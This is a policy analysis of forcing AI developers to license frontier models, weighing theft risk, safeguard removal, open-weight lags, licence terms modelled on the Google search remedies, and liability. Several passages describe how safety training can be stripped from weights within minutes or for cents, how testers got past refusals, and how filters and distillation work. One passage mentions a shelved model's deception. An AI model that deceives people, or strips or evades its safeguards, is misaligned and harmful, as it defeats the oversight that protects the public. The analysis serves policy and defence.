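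OpenAI has since said that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. The shelved model is better evidence than this statement, because a company benefits from appearing careful.

Companies may also keep other models in-house. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who describe a rapidly widening gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Anthropic and OpenAI could both hold back their strongest models without either having a lead, as long as each believed the other was waiting too.

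That belief may be hard to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a race in which firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals do. When they cannot observe each other clearly, they enter a war of attrition, where each keeps going in the hope that the other will stop first.

These cases do not show whether a lead makes delays possible. If it does, a compulsory licence on current models directly threatens those delays. If delays depend more on having another product to sell, the licence would still make them harder by reducing what that product earns. It would do the least damage where developers hold back because their competitors do, provided that licensees also hold back.

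### Licences on unreleased models

A developer that holds back a dangerous model gives up sales so that nobody outside the company can use it. In the royalty example, a two-month delay cost $1 billion of margin. If a government could license unreleased models, the developer would still lose those sales, but a licensee might release the model anyway. The developer could then reasonably decide it was better to release the model first, with its own safeguards.

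Forced sharing can go wrong even if no licensee is reckless. Suppose five companies hold the same dangerous model, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one of them will release it is 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single owner.

Hosted access can keep a model away from customers who would misuse it, but it doesn't change how the model itself behaves. OpenAI's objection to GPT-6.1 Astra concerned the model's deception, which well-meaning customers would also have encountered through a hosted service.

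The simplest protection is to allow licences only on publicly released models. But a developer might then keep its best model private for commercial reasons, to avoid licensing it, and use it to speed up its own research. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as after release, and a model that deceives people is dangerous to its own developer too. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, more hidden capability would also make it harder for competitors to trust each other enough to slow down.

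A guaranteed delay between release and licensing would weaken this incentive and also protect research spending. The government could separately require developers to tell a safety regulator about powerful internal models, without giving anyone a right to use them.

### Agreed limits

An agreement among developers could give them the time for tests that a leading developer now gets from its lead. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of other leading companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, soon voiced support. In November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

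Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and does not limit how fast they develop new models. Gan therefore expects it to make development somewhat safer without slowing the race.

Even a modest limit on all developers could reduce the risk of catastrophe more than restraint by one company. In Gan's main scenario, a rule that delays all three developers by at most 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. If only one developer chooses to almost stop its capability research, the chance falls only to 57 per cent, because its rivals slow down much less.

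University of Chicago research supports a more optimistic view of individual companies, in which one company's convincing commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. A developer would find it harder to make such a commitment if the government could order it to share its technology with a company that had not made one.

Compulsory licensing could also complicate a wider agreement to slow down, because any licensee able to train frontier models would have to join and have its computing monitored. Competition authorities may also be suspicious. Gan mentions antitrust concerns about the accord's regular meetings on standards, and a government that orders licences to increase competition might well regard such an agreement as collusion.

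A developer that secretly exceeds the limit improves its chance of winning the commercial prize. Confiscating the income from the resulting model and forbidding its use would be a better penalty than compulsory licensing. Either penalty would make breaking the agreement much less profitable, but licensing would also spread exactly the kind of model that the limit is supposed to prevent.

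## Misuse when more parties hold the weights

A developer that hands over a model's weights passes on all of the model's abilities but only some of its safeguards. The added risk of misuse depends on how well each new holder protects and supervises its copy, and on what criminals can already download for free. The evidence comes from AI companies and government testers, and nearly all of it concerns hacking, with much less public evidence on other dangers such as help with biological weapons.

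### Safeguards in the weights and on the host

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with two levels of safeguard, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's protections cover cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Since the model is the same, the difference must lie mainly in how Anthropic's computers handle each request. In the original Fable 5, small AI systems called classifiers checked requests and answers for signs of dangerous use. When they flagged a request, an older and weaker model answered it instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic. The company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a user who found a small gap would usually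 reach only something harmless.

Other safeguards depend on watching users over time. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic retains customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over many requests. In November 2025 the company disrupted an espionage campaign that used no more hacking techniques than attackers it rates as medium-risk do. Anthropic considers the campaign far more dangerous because the attackers had an AI agent link the steps together. A filter that examines one request at a time could easily miss how the steps are linked.

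Of the main safeguards, only safety training is part of the weights:

| Safeguard | Where it works | After a transfer of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the weights | The licensee receives it but can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | On the host's computers | The licensee has to run its own |
| Monitoring | On the host's computers | The developer cannot see how the licensee's customers use the model |
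| Account checks and bans | On the host's computers | A user whom one company bans can go to another |
| Fixes for new weaknesses | On the host's computers or in new weights | Each licensee decides whether to install them |
| Recall | On the host's computers | The developer cannot switch off other copies |

After the June 2026 export order, Anthropic alone could switch off and repair Fable 5 for every customer. If ten licensees had held the weights, all ten would have had to do the same, and a licensee in another country could have kept running the model anyway.

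*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes safety training as "often easily reversible" for anyone with the weights. In mid-2026 the institute tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks, and their safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers easily got past its refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an earlier AISI finding that removing safeguards can take only minutes.

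These tests cannot show how well a frontier developer's best safety training would resist removal, since the companies behind the two open-weight models may have put less work into theirs. But nobody has yet demonstrated safety training that reliably resists determined attempts at removal by someone who holds the weights, so a government should assume that a licensee could remove it.

Hosted access has the same weakness if customers can retrain the model. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to undo the safety training of a hosted model for less than 20 cents. The model was old, but a compulsory licence for hosted access should still let the host check any version a licensee retrains.

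The two-level design also makes it easy to license more than intended. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a model, a licence on Fable's weights would also give the licensee Mythos. Limiting licences to publicly released models would not prevent this, because Fable is on public sale. The authority would have to ask which safeguards made the public release acceptable and whether the licensee would have them too.

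### The risk of theft

Each extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If every holder has the same independent chance p of losing them in a year, the chance that at least one of n holders does so is:

chance of a theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each holder of the weights has an independent 2 per cent chance of having them stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is 2 per cent with one holder, 18 per cent with ten and 45 per cent with thirty. The 2 per cent is an assumption, as no public data appear to show how often AI companies lose weights. One theft is enough to cause harm because the thief can make unlimited copies.

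Some holders would be more careful than others. Suppose eight of the ten each have a 1 per cent risk of theft and the other two each have a 6 per cent risk, so the average is still 2 per cent. The chance of at least one theft is still about 18 per cent, but it would be less than 8 per cent without the two careless holders. A government could therefore remove most of the risk by refusing a few careless applicants, if it could identify them.

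A thief who wants a particular model can target whichever holder is easiest to steal from, so the developer's own security matters less once companies with weaker security hold the same weights. The developer is likely to have more security staff than most licensees.

The risks would also be correlated, since several holders might use the same cloud provider or security software. If half of each holder's 2 per cent risk came from a flaw common to all ten, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 18 to about 10 per cent, because the thefts would tend to happen together. But a flaw shared by ten companies is worth more to an attacker than a flaw in one, so more people would look for it, and each holder's risk could rise above 2 per cent.

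A model can also reach criminals without a theft. A licensee might sell access without checking its customers, or an employee might leak the weights. Security conditions and liability for harm could make both less likely, but only where a court can enforce them against the licensee.

### What attackers can already get

A stolen or carelessly licensed model does harm only to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. Anthropic applies this principle in its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw just before then would have been dangerous, but one with the same result today would score zero because every security scanner detects it.

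The obvious comparison for a licence on weights is with the best open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates, as of 16 October 2026, that they trail hosted models by six to seven months in hacking ability. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The tests differ, so the October figure does not necessarily mean the gap has widened again.

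The gap may be shorter for general capabilities. Epoch AI found that it averaged four months from January to late May 2026, equal to 8 points on its index of model capability, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. However, *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests show. This estimate relies on tests with private questions. According to the analysis, some of these tests may have run open models through services that made them perform worse.

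An average can also hide sudden jumps. AISI has seen some of its largest increases in AI hacking ability in two hosted models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps.

The danger of a theft depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the licensed model. The table below assumes that ten holders each face a 2 per cent yearly risk of theft, and that a theft matters only while the licensed model is ahead. It includes a longer lag because public tests may understate the gap.

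| Licensees receive the weights | Time still ahead, 6.5-month lag | Chance of a theft in that time | Time still ahead, 13-month lag | Chance of a theft in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 6.5 months | 10% | 13 months | 20% |
| After 3 months | 3.5 months | 6% | 10 months | 15% |
| After 6 months | 0.5 months | 1% | 7 months | 11% |
| After 12 months | None | 0% | 1 month | 2% |

A year's delay therefore removes nearly all of the added risk of theft, even if the true lag is twice the October estimate. It also removes most of the reason for the licence, because few organisations would pay a royalty for a model when they can download an equally good one for free. Those that might include a public body that is not allowed to use Chinese models, or a company whose product needs something the old model does unusually well.

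Running costs make an old model even less attractive. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. A licensee could set its own prices but would have to pay for the computing.

Most customers want a new model for programming, research or office work, and only a few of its abilities are dangerous. Hosted access can supply the useful abilities while filters block most of the dangerous ones, as Fable does. A licence on the weights cannot separate them this way, so whoever drafts it would have to choose between a dangerous new model and a harmless old one.

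### What attackers are doing now

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining automated tools, originally built for testing defences, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The tools let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

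This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that most hacking groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. Criminals also have specialised hacking models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes some that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and ran on private computers.

An article in Lawfare describes open-weight models as already extremely useful for organising attacks. It cites an independent test in which Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, was competitive with the best hosted models on structured hacking tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If attackers can do this much with cheap models, access to one more old model should make little difference.

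Newer open-weight models are more capable. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The model succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

The November report describes what attackers achieved with models they could get, and the best hosted models are more capable, so it does not show that a licence on a new frontier model would be safe. A week later the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in frontier models has changed the risk for all organisations. Spreading the weights of such a model would give defenders less time to prepare.

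Criminals can also buy hosted access through illegal resellers. A compulsory licence that let many companies resell access would give criminals more places to buy it. The host could limit this by checking the final customers itself, but licensees may object to giving their customer lists to a competitor.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival without a model's weights can still imitate the model by training on its answers, which AI companies call distillation. In June 2026 Anthropic told a US Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign against Anthropic's models so far. A month later the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of using distillation to train Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model.

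It is unclear how much Kimi K3 relied on copying other models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) finds no evidence that K3 learned from Mythos. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) reports that several people he spoke to doubted K3 could have learned from Fable 5, which had been available only briefly and was offline for part of that time. He also expects copied models to stay well behind the originals, because copying can begin only after the originals are released.

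A company that hosts a model can at least make it harder to copy. When a request to Fable 5 looked like distillation, a weaker model answered it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A licensee with the weights could generate as many answers as its computers allowed, with nobody watching, and use them to train a smaller model that was cheaper to run. It could then claim that the licence did not cover the smaller model.

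Under compulsory hosted access, thousands of customers might send requests through one licensee's account, which would make it harder for the developer to notice a rival among them collecting training data to copy the model.

Copying may also be one reason the open-weight lag is so short. If developers got better at preventing copying, the lag could grow, and a year-old licensed model would be more useful and more dangerous than one is today. A delay fixed in law would not account for this, so the authority would need to measure the lag again before each licence.

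### The case for openness

Many of the arguments for open-weight models also apply to compulsory licences. AISI warns that publishing the weights of dangerous models creates a permanent risk, but it also lists benefits. Users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires the weights, including part of AISI's own work on model transparency.

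Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in a breach involving OpenAI. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A hosted model's filters can block defenders' work, because testing one's own network looks much like attacking it. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 blocks some legitimate security work.

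Critics reply that attackers adapt faster. Papadatos, one such critic, points out in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC also thinks AI will favour attackers for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. This seems right for weak organisations with old software, and most victims have far less technical skill than Hugging Face.

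Open weights also spread power. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and others signed an open letter against new restrictions on open-weight models. In the letter, which Masnick quotes, they argue that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands", and that customers who hold the weights do not depend on a single supplier. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open weights because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model, but that does not make the argument wrong.

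Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that poorer countries need open-weight models. Only 39 countries host public cloud computing centres, and only 30 of them offer the chips needed for AI. Most governments therefore cannot train a frontier model, and many have to send their citizens' data abroad to use one. A small open-weight model may be the only capable system they can run themselves.

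He also argues that restrictions may push use of AI out of sight without reducing it. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using AI tools their employer had banned. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that limits on weights increase serious misuse. That would happen only if criminals gained more from going underground than they lost in capability.

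A compulsory licence would bring only some of these benefits. If the licensees were ten large companies that kept the weights secret, power would be a little less concentrated, but outside researchers would gain nothing and the public would still bear the risk of theft from all ten. To help research, the government would have to license researchers as well, perhaps for testing only.

Gomes prefers safeguards in the hardware. Special chips could verify what software is running, or keep a model's weights encrypted even during use. A licensee could then run the model on its own premises without being able to read or alter the weights. This would combine much of the independence of holding weights with much of the control of hosting. But Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack these features and that nobody has made such checks work at large scale.

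He also considers subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which would keep more of the use auditable. A compulsory licence for hosted access would have a similar effect. A country that did not want to depend on a foreign company could ask for a local custodian, but that would add another place from which the weights could be stolen.

### Anthropic's reply and staged access

Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded to the July letter by denying that the company had ever sought a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE. He wants governments to control exports of powerful chips, prevent industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, whether or not their weights are public. The US government's voluntary scheme reportedly reviews only some closed models.

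In his headline, Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. He sees distillation as learning from other people's work, much as AI companies learned from books. Anthropic would gain commercially if its rivals could not copy its models. Testing dangerous models before their weights spread is easier to defend than restricting distillation, because it would be just as sensible if Anthropic did not exist.

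Under Amodei's standard, a government could license the weights of a model that had passed such tests, but not those of Mythos 5.2. The decision would depend on what the model can do, not on whether its developer had published it.

Staged release lets developers widen access as the danger falls. Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in stages, and by November had expanded its programmes for applicants from cybersecurity and the life sciences. It blocks some high-risk security work in Fable 5 until it can better confirm who is asking. Gomes lists staged release and testing before release among the norms that can filter out the most foreseeable harms.

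A compulsory licence could work in similar stages. Licensees would begin with hosted access, and an authority would release the weights only once freely available models had the same dangerous abilities. That test would protect defenders better than a fixed date, especially after a jump like the one in April 2026. It would also leave little to license by the time the weights were released, so most of the benefit would have to come from hosted access.

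The wait should probably be longer for biology. Software companies can repair a flaw within days, but there is no equivalent fix for a dangerous pathogen. AISI cautions that its estimate of the lag covers only hacking, and a model could match the frontier in hacking while remaining far behind in biology, or the reverse.

### Which safeguards would still be worth paying for

Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. It had a commercial reason to, because the safeguards allowed it to sell the model to the public. A compulsory licence on the weights would weaken that reason, since a licensee could sell the same model without the safeguards.

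A licensee that left out the safeguards might even have the better product. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the previous version, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test. The two models have identical weights, and the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Fable 5.1 lost the points because its safeguards were triggered by mistake. Ordinary programmers could therefore prefer the licensee's version, which would put pressure on the developer to loosen its own safeguards.

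Those filters would also prevent less harm. If nine of ten companies have excellent filters, a persistent attacker can use the tenth. The nine companies' filters would still stop careless or impulsive misuse, but a developer that works on filters mainly to prevent serious attacks would have good reason to question whether they were still worth the money.

Compulsory licensing would make safety built into the weights relatively more valuable, because it applies to the customers of every licensee that doesn't remove it, and removing it takes at least some effort. A developer that expects to lose control of its weights also has more reason to study safeguards that survive tampering. While a model stays on the developer's own computers, these safeguards matter mainly if the weights are stolen.

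A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. A licensee would then have to teach the model the missing knowledge, which is harder than removing a refusal. But the developer could no longer offer that knowledge to trusted users in the way Anthropic does with Mythos. Hospitals and software companies would lose a tool for finding their own weaknesses, unless the developer trained a second model for them at considerable expense.

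Whether a developer shifts spending from filters to the weights also depends on what it gains from safer weights. Licensees may not pay more for them, and some would prefer a model that refuses less. Unless the law rewards or requires durable safeguards, a developer could respond to a licence by spending less on filters and no more on making the weights safer.

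## Licence conditions and liability for harm

A compulsory licence on a medicine removes only the patent owner's right to object. Natco still needed approval from India's drug regulator to sell sorafenib. A generic manufacturer usually must show that its pill contains the same active ingredient as the original and that patients absorb it the same way. Inspectors can visit the factory, and the regulator can order a recall. A licensee therefore cannot undercut the patent owner by skipping quality control.

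The equivalent check on a licensed model would have to cover the whole service, because a licensee with the weights could alter them or leave out the filters. An authority would need to test the service before launch and again after each significant change. The United States has no regulator that must approve a model before it goes on sale, so the licence itself would have to contain the safety rules.

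### Who qualifies: the Google search case

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) orders Google to share some of its search data with "qualified competitors" and to supply them with search results under five-year licences. Both search engines and AI chatbot companies can qualify. The order to share data excludes Google's algorithms and post-trained language models, so the case is a better guide to the terms of a licence than to whether a court would order a company to license a model.

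To qualify, a company must:

- meet security standards that a committee of five technical experts recommends and the government approves
- accept regular security and privacy audits by that committee
- show a plan to invest and compete in search or search advertising
- pose no risk to US national security.

It must prove all this again every year. Google pays for the committee but chooses only one of its members. Members may not work for Google or a competitor while serving or for a year afterwards.

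Most of these conditions would suit a licence on a model. The exception is the plan to compete, which would favour companies that intend to train their own frontier models and so add to the race. An authority could instead ask applicants which customers they would serve that the developer does not.

Courthouse News reports that a Justice Department lawyer urged Mehta not to put too many limits on who could qualify. That makes sense for search data, where a strict test mainly protects Google. A strict test is easier to justify for model weights, because a few careless holders can account for most of the risk of theft.

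The European Union has a parallel scheme under its Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sets out numerical tests. An applicant must have run a search service in the EU for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly users there. Google checks whether applicants meet these tests and whether they are controlled by a foreign state that poses a serious security risk. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that public authorities should make the security judgment, and that the funding test shuts out excellent companies with little capital. The first objection applies equally to AI. A developer may know a lot about an applicant's security, but it should give its evidence to an independent body and let that body decide.

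Neither scheme asks whether a company could pay for the harm it might cause.

### The state of the appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Judge Mehta to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. It argued that if it handed over its trade secrets and then won, it could not recover them, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share* (2026). Mehta refused for the time being on 7 May. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order* quotes him as saying that the licence terms, the safeguards and the identity of the qualified competitors were "far from established". The Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension, according to MLex (2026).

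The government has appealed too, because it wants to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026. Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026) reports that Google also appealed against the European decision in September.

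Mehta decided on these remedies in September 2025, and more than a year later no competitor appears to have received any data. A frontier model would be out of date by then. Google's point about secrets also suggests that a court could let hosted access to an AI model begin during an appeal, because it can end that access if the developer wins, but should hold back the weights until the appeals are over.

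### What the licensee would have to do

A licence could require the licensee's service to block dangerous requests at least as well as the developer's does. Licensees then could not gain an advantage by leaving out filters that annoy ordinary customers, which would protect the developer's return on building those filters. The authority should also set a minimum, because otherwise every licensee could relax its filters as soon as the developer did.

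Companies that receive Google's data may not sell or share it without permission, and may use it only for search, search advertising or AI chatbots. Google is required to provide search results only for queries from human users in the United States, which stops a competitor from harvesting results automatically. A model licence could not copy that rule because much legitimate use of AI is automated. The host would have to look for suspicious patterns instead.

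Under Judge Mehta's remedy in the Google search case, a qualified competitor can use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of its American queries in the first year, and for a falling share after that. He wants the limit to make competitors independent. In frontier AI, the same rule would push licensees to train their own models, so a licence aimed at safety should let them keep depending on the developer.

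The European scheme requires an independent audit before a company receives any data, another within six months, and then at least one a year. The company must keep the data in a separate computing environment and may not use it to train general-purpose AI models. Wolters Kluwer adds that any AI model built with the data must be tested before release to check that it does not reproduce the data. An audit before access is particularly important for model weights, since a later audit may find a problem only after the weights have leaked.

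When somebody finds a new way around a model's safeguards, the developer should have to send every licensee a fix, and licensees should have to install it by a deadline. A fix to a filter is fairly easy to pass on, but a fix to the weights may not work on a copy that the licensee has retrained. The licence could therefore allow only alterations that leave the licensee able to apply later fixes, or make the licensee responsible for producing its own.

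Licensees should report serious misuse quickly, but they may hesitate if the reports go to a competitor. Mehta faced a similar problem with the business plans that applicants submit to the committee. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) lets Google request the information behind a recommendation to certify a company only if Google believes in good faith that it needs the information to decide whether to object. Mehta worried that broader access would discourage companies from speaking openly. An AI authority could likewise give the developer the technical details it needs to fix the problem but withhold customers' names.

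**Revocation.** If Google believes a competitor has broken the terms for search results, it can act immediately but must tell the committee at the same time. For search advertisements, it must give notice before acting. If the government objects and goes to court, Google must wait up to two weeks, or longer if the judge intervenes. Acting immediately suits a dangerous model better, but a quick review should follow in case the developer has cut off a competitor without good reason.

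### Who should hold the weights

All these terms are easy to write into a contract. Whether anyone can enforce them depends mostly on who holds the weights:

| Term | Licensee holds the weights | Custodian holds a copy | Developer hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Licensee runs them | Custodian runs them | Developer runs them |
| Limits on use | Auditors see only the copies they are shown | Custodian can block requests | Developer can block requests |
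| Fixes | Each licensee installs them | Custodian installs them for all | Developer installs them for all |
| Revocation | Nobody can confirm deletion | Immediate | Immediate |
| Main weakness | Little control after the transfer | One more place to steal from | Developer may favour its own service |

An audit of a licensee that holds the weights can confirm that its official service has good filters, but it cannot rule out a second copy running elsewhere. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law raised a related objection to the draft European measures on Google's search data, warning that a wide range of recipients creates more weak points and that contracts and technical safeguards were not enough. Search data at least goes out of date and cannot carry out an attack by itself.

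Licence terms are easiest to enforce when the developer hosts the model, but the developer has little reason to serve its competitors well. Wolters Kluwer points out that when the price covers only costs, the owner gains nothing from more licensees and is tempted to delay access or make it less useful. Google's earlier European programme shows how much less useful access can become. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, Google's privacy method removed at least 90 per cent of unique queries from the data, and the programme attracted one licensee, which took only a small sample.

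The American judgment against Google gives its competitors some protection. Google must give qualified competitors the same speed and reliability as its other customers get. It may ask about their users only when necessary, for example to detect abuse, and may keep or use their queries only to the limited extent existing contracts allow. Similar terms in an AI licence would let a developer watch for misuse but not study its competitors' customers.

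A custodian, such as a cloud company or a public computing centre, could run the model for all licensees and report only misuse to the developer. It would have less reason than the developer to sabotage the service. But few organisations have enough computing power, and some of those that do, such as Microsoft, own part of a developer. The custodian would also need the developer's cooperation to keep the filters up to date. It is probably best to start with the developer hosting the model under an independent monitor, and to keep a custodian in reserve in case the developer obstructs access.

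### Who pays for a $1 billion harm

Liability rules matter most where licence terms are hard to enforce. Suppose a licensee holds a model's weights and has $50 million in assets. Without further precautions, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that criminals will use its service to cause $1 billion of harm.

In this example, the figures are invented and each company considers only its own costs. The model has some chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The licensee could lower that chance by one percentage point by spending $3 million a year on filters and monitoring. The developer could lower it by half a point by spending $4 million a year on hard-to-remove safeguards in the model's weights. Both measures are worth more than they cost, because they would prevent $10 million and $5 million of expected harm a year, respectively.

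If only the licensee is liable, it can lose no more than its $50 million. Precautions would save it 1 per cent of that, or $500,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $3 million on them. The developer saves nothing by taking its own precautions. The victims receive 5 cents for each dollar they lose.

If only the developer is liable, its safeguards save it $5 million a year, so it pays for them. The licensee then has no financial reason to prevent harm, and the developer cannot make it run filters, even though filters would prevent more harm than the developer's safeguards and cost less.

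Sharing the liability sounds fairer, but the result depends on what happens when the licensee runs out of money:

| Who is liable | Licensee's saving from $3m of work | Developer's saving from $4m of work | Chance of harm each year | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensee | $0.5m | None | 2% | $50m |
| Developer | None | $5m | 1.5% | $1bn |
| Each owes half | $0.5m | $2.5m | 2% | $550m |
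| Both, and developer covers any shortfall | $0.5m | $4.75m | 1.5% | $1bn |

Splitting liability equally between the developer and the licensee prevents no more harm than making the licensee liable alone, because neither company would save enough in damages to justify the cost of its precautions. If the developer has to cover damages the licensee cannot pay, the developer takes precautions again, but the licensee still does not.

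Making the developer liable for harm caused by a licensee it did not choose has another drawback. In the earlier royalty example, a 4 per cent royalty brought in $72 million a year, or $7.2 million from each licensee if there were ten of equal size. For each licensee, the developer would face $15 million a year in expected damages and $4 million for safeguards, so it would lose almost $12 million a year on every licence. That loss would give it a strong reason to leave dangerous abilities out of its models, which is good for safety, but an equally strong reason to keep its best models secret.

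The problem largely disappears under hosted access. A developer that hosts the model can take both precautions, and if it is liable, it saves $15 million a year by spending $7 million. The chance of harm falls to 0.5 per cent. If a custodian runs the filters, the custodian should be liable for failures in them.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, draw a similar principle from nuclear power, where operators with inadequate security are liable for harm that others cause. They conclude that AI companies should remain responsible for harm from their systems even when others misuse them. That is reasonable when a company chooses its customers, but under a compulsory licence on weights, the licensee runs the model and is therefore the counterpart of the nuclear operator.

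### Insurance and bonds

The licensee in the example would take care if it stood to lose at least $300 million, since 1 per cent of that equals the $3 million cost. A government could achieve this by requiring insurance or a bond.

With full insurance, the premium would have to cover $20 million a year in expected harm, or $10 million if the licensee runs good filters. Spending $3 million on filters would save the licensee $10 million in premiums, and victims would receive the full $1 billion. The licensee has this incentive only if the insurer can check the filters and charges less for good ones. If every licensee pays the same premium, insurance compensates victims but gives licensees no reason to be careful. The licence should therefore entitle insurers to see the results of its audits.

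A bond is money that the licensee's backers lose if its service causes harm. If a parent company put up $300 million, the group would have $350 million at stake, and the precautions would save it $3.5 million a year, just enough to justify taking them. The victims would still receive only about a third of their losses.

A company with $50 million may not be able to afford either. Some small licensees would drop out, which would defeat part of the purpose of the licence. But if a licensee cannot earn enough to cover the harm it is likely to cause, the public is in effect subsidising it. A government that considers the licensee's service valuable could openly pay part of the premium, as long as careless licensees still paid more.

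Insurers may also refuse coverage, because they have little data on serious AI harm and because licensees that run the same model could all fail in the same week from one flaw. The United States faced a comparable problem with nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident to the insurance it can obtain. Victims can expect quick payment up to the limit, but the limit does not reduce the damage itself. A similar limit for AI would weaken the incentive to prevent the worst harms.

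Insurance for the licensee does not give the developer a reason to build durable safeguards. A government could also make the developer pay for harm if it handed over weights without safeguards that met a published standard. In the example, the developer would then spend $4 million a year to avoid at least $10 million in expected damages, even if the licensee ran good filters. If the licensee were also insured, the chance of harm would fall to 0.5 per cent, the same as under hosted access. However, nobody has yet shown that safeguards in the weights can resist a determined licensee, so there may be no useful standard to publish.

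### Current law on altered copies

No court appears to have decided whether a developer is liable for harm caused by a copy of its model that someone else altered, let alone a copy that a government forced it to share.

In the United States, state courts would mostly apply general rules on negligence and defective products, though they have not settled whether a model counts as a product. Older cases about modified machines support arguments both for and against liability. In 1980 New York's highest court ruled that the maker of a plastic-moulding machine was not liable for defective design after a factory had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. In 1998, in a case about a meat grinder whose owner had removed the guard, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn users about the danger of such a change. On this reasoning, a developer might not be liable if a licensee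 removes a model's safeguards, provided the developer had warned about the risk.

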